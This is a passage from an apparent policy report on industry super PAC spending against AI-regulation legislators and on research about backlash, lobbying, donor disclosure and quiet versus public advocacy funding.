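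These warnings were useful for raising money, but they also made losing more damaging, because supporters who had said publicly that a defeat would frighten legislators could not easily say afterward that it meant little. NOTUS described the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. A legislator who saw only the headline would have learned that the industry had opposed a candidate who had written an AI law, and that he had lost.

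Bores rose from relative obscurity to come within four points of winning a seat in Congress, with $19 million of outside help. Kovacevich thought Public First was sending its own message, that legislators who lead on AI regulation can count on its support. But its donors could not spend $13 million on every state legislator the industry attacked, and Kovacevich doubted there would be another contest like this one. A legislator without national attention might face the same attacks with little of that support.

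### Whether state legislators became more cautious

There is little evidence so far on how legislators reacted. The clearest case is Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator. Axios reports that the White House pressed him earlier in 2026 to drop a bill on AI transparency. He later criticized AI super PACs and technology "oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won on the day Bores lost. He said he would keep working on AI policy.

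Fiefia's victory shows that a politician in a Republican state can defy the industry's allies without ending his career. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the pressure Axios described came from the White House rather than from millions of dollars in advertising, and he had chosen his position before Bores lost. Reporters would also be much less likely to cover legislators who decided to keep quiet.

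Most state legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year, so the sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first real test. A count of AI bills could miss the effect, since a cautious legislator might still introduce a bill on faked images while avoiding one that binds the largest developers. Fewer sponsors or weaker terms on bills like the RAISE Act would be more revealing, especially if the change came from legislators who hope to run for Congress.

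## What studies show about backlash and about naming donors

Voters in New York's 12th district saw attacks on Bores, advertisements supporting him and news stories about both, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. Experiments can separate such effects by randomly assigning what people see. Large random samples of issues can show how often opposition appears. No known study of either kind covers catastrophic-risk philanthropy, so the best evidence comes from research on gay rights, lobbying in Washington and campaign advertising.

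### Public opinion after gains in gay rights

Scholars warned for decades that winning rights too quickly, especially in court, would turn the public against the winners. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) looked for this effect, defining backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo.

In June 2013, researchers recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four news stories to read. Three were invented reports about gay rights in Oregon, in which a court legalized same-sex marriage, the legislature legalized it, or a gay pride parade took place. The fourth was about gun control and served as a comparison. Participants then rated their warmth toward gays and lesbians, their support for same-sex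 marriage, and how important the issue was to them.

None of the stories produced a backlash, even among evangelical Christians and people who favor social hierarchy, whom Bishin and colleagues had considered most likely to react based on earlier research. Because an invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, they also studied responses to a real event, the Supreme Court's two major rulings in favor of same-sex marriage on June 26. Over the next few days, a new sample read the gun control story and answered the same questions. Their answers barely differed from those given before the rulings.

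Bishin and colleagues' comparison covered only a few days, so it cannot rule out a slower change, and its participants, who do paid tasks online, are not typical of the country. The researchers also checked their result against large surveys and again found no backlash. Some other studies found that support for gay rights fell after earlier court rulings, but these drops often seem to have been brief.

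This result may not carry over to AI. By 2013 many Americans had held views on same-sex marriage for years, and support was rising. Opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change, especially if the parties take opposite sides, as they did on climate change. The researchers also tested reactions to policy victories, and didn't tell participants who had paid for the campaigns behind them.

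### The campaign against Iowa's judges

In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) argue that leaders and donors who already opposed gay rights organized people who already agreed with them. This could explain why reporters kept describing a backlash even if opinion did not turn. They tested the argument in Iowa, which many people regarded as a classic case of backlash. The state's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in April 2009, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its justices, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them.

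About 27 percent of Iowans had agreed with the ruling, so the justices' opponents did not need to change anyone's mind. A defeated candidate for governor launched their campaign in August 2010, 16 months after the ruling. It raised $990,851 from six contributions. About 1 percent of the money came from within the state, compared with an average of almost 62 percent in comparable contests elsewhere. More than 100 pastors spoke against the justices before the vote, and advertisements reminded people to turn over their ballots because the judicial contest was on the back.

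These records show who paid for the campaign, but not how many Iowans would have voted against the justices without it. National groups may have chosen Iowa because voters there were already angry. Bishin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a test that would decide between the two explanations.

Their account still fits catastrophic risks better than the 2013 experiments do. Existing industries and activists led most of the opposition to climate and AI policy. The same process could explain why Furuta and Bromley found more opposition groups in countries with stronger environmental commitments. The Iowa justices' defenders were also slow to respond to the campaign. They first organized as a charity, which could not campaign in the election, and a group that could campaign began advertising less than three weeks before the vote.

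### Opposition and money on 98 issues

Most case studies follow campaigns that attracted attention. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked Washington lobbyists about the last federal issue they had worked on, however obscure. They chose the lobbyists' organizations at random from disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a better chance of selection. This gave them a sample of 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to Medicare payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

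Among the sides that wanted to change a policy, 63 percent named an organized interest as an active opponent, while 26 percent reported no active opponents. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a lack of organized opposition was a good predictor of failure, because defenders of a policy can wait to see whether a challenge gains momentum. In a paper from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) report that these defenders engaged in far fewer activities than their challengers.

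A campaign can fail without organized opposition, as the effort to repeal the 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills did. In 2000, nearly 100 groups wanted the repeal, and the House passed it with only two votes against. But the Senate gave priority to other business, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone.

Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten of the issues during the first two years, and on about six in ten after four years. This favors whoever wants no change. In Congress, it usually helps AI companies resist new rules, but in 2025 it helped safety groups because the industry was asking for a new law to override the states.

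Money predicted very little. The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials and committee leaders as allies | 56% | 55 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Business assets and income | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| White House or party leaders as allies | 45% | 31 |

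None of these percentages differs significantly from an even chance. But with only 64 issues, a result of 52 percent would not be surprising even if the side that spent more on lobbying really won 60 percent of the time. Most sides also included both rich and poor groups, which made it harder to detect an advantage for the rich ones. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

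This doesn't mean a campaign would do just as well without money. Groups base their spending partly on their rivals and on the chance that a policy will change. A side may therefore spend most when it is most likely to lose, which would hide any benefit from the spending. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) interprets the finding similarly, arguing that the two sides' resources cancel out.

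The study supports the idea that opponents react, but it does not estimate how much opposition grows as advocacy grows. It also does not show whether opponents react to the advocates' money or to the prospect of a new law. Its findings about lobbying probably apply to climate and AI bills, which have to pass through the same committees and Senate. They are a weaker guide to election spending, because the fieldwork ended eight years before super PACs existed and voters paid little attention to most of the issues studied.

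### When viewers learn who paid

Advocates who hide their donors hope the message will work better without the names. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, tested this with an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group. They varied the amount and form of information participants received about the interests behind it. Participants who saw information about the donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who did not. Dowling and Wichowsky suggest that voters discount an advertisement once they know more about who is behind it.

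Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective* describes a 2015 study by the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors political advertising. In the study, an attack ad from an unknown group worked better than one from a rival candidate, but the two worked equally well once viewers knew who the group's donors were. Disclosure did not favor groups with small donors over groups with large donors, so dislike of the very rich probably does not explain the effect.

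Secrecy can also backfire. Raw Story (2013) headlined its report on Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment with the claim that keeping donors secret hurt an attack advertisement more than naming them. This seems to conflict with the advantage of unknown groups, unless secrecy does harm only when something draws attention to it. Viewers may not think about donors when they see an unfamiliar name, but they have a reason to be suspicious if they hear that the group is hiding its donors.

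Viewers normally learn little from the disclosure they see. In randomized experiments based on different states' rules, Lesenyie found that, in most cases, naming only an uninformative group made no difference compared with no disclosure. *Reading the Fine Print* describes how groups choose names that suggest ordinary citizens, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes." The AI networks' super PACs do much the same. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission, part of Leading the Future, promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to his support for technology investment to "defeat China."

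No known experiment has tested what happens when viewers learn that AI donors paid for a message. The nearest evidence is a Politico poll from April 2026, which Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, reported. It surveyed 2,035 adults, according to TokenPost. Respondents were less willing to support a candidate aligned with a group that wanted weaker AI rules than one aligned with a group that wanted stricter rules. Support was stronger for candidates with ties to climate groups. (The polling firm, Public First, is not the super PAC network of the same name.)

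The poll described each group by its aims, so people may have been judging the policy rather than the money. The answers about climate groups suggest that a donor's identity could even help when people like the cause. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported on another poll, in which voters viewed AI money more negatively than AIPAC's.

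The disclosure experiments are most relevant to races like those in Oregon and New York, where little-known super PACs bought advertisements. They are much less relevant to research grants or congressional fellowships, because the people who react to those are mainly reporters, legislators and rival groups, who have more time than television viewers to find out who paid.

### Quiet funding or a wider conflict

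Donors also have to decide how much attention a campaign should attract. In 1960 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a dispute gains by drawing more people into it, because newcomers can change the balance of power. He argued that the winning side would rather keep the dispute small.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) applies a similar idea to companies. Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers had the most influence when the public was not paying attention. In his account, they relied more on lobbying and on legislators' deference to their expertise than on campaign donations. Groups with less money could win by getting the press to cover an issue the public cared about. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) notes that powerful Danish unions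 also benefit from quiet negotiations, so the advantage is not limited to business.

American evidence supports the same conclusion. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, which found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues, including a dispute between banks and credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders with a friendly local image. A banking lobbyist told the researchers that the industry had realized it could not win by appealing to the public.

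But publicity does not always help the weaker side. Culpepper also describes how Swiss business groups helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a danger to small and medium-sized companies.

The case for quiet funding is that opponents cannot react to what they haven't noticed. RAND's drafts reached the White House before most critics of AI regulation knew about them. But this approach works best when a few officials can act alone, and their actions can be easy to undo, as when President Trump revoked the executive order. Passing a new law requires attention, and a third of the sides seeking change in the 98-issue study said that inattention or a lack of support had hurt them. Companies are also usually strongest when lobbying is quiet, since they have more lobbyists and know more about their own products.

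AI safety groups have reason to want a wider conflict, because most voters share at least some of their concerns. The industry has partly created one. Axios found that the industry's election spending had made AI a more visible issue, and by late October Sledge was reporting that AI super PACs had changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Kelsey Piper's criticism of the Fairshake method rests on much the same reasoning as Culpepper's book, but voters rank AI low among their concerns, which makes both arguments harder to apply here.

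Quiet funding draws more criticism than open funding if somebody exposes it. The reporting on Horizon's funding let critics attack how the money moved as well as the policies it might promote, although the fellowship kept growing. NPR's own public editor criticized it more for failing to mention its Ploughshares grants than for the grants themselves.

A donor can avoid publicity without secrecy by publishing its grants but not advertising them. Ploughshares listed its NPR grant in its annual report. Critics still attacked the foundation over the grant, but it could point to the report when Pompeo later accused it of secrecy.
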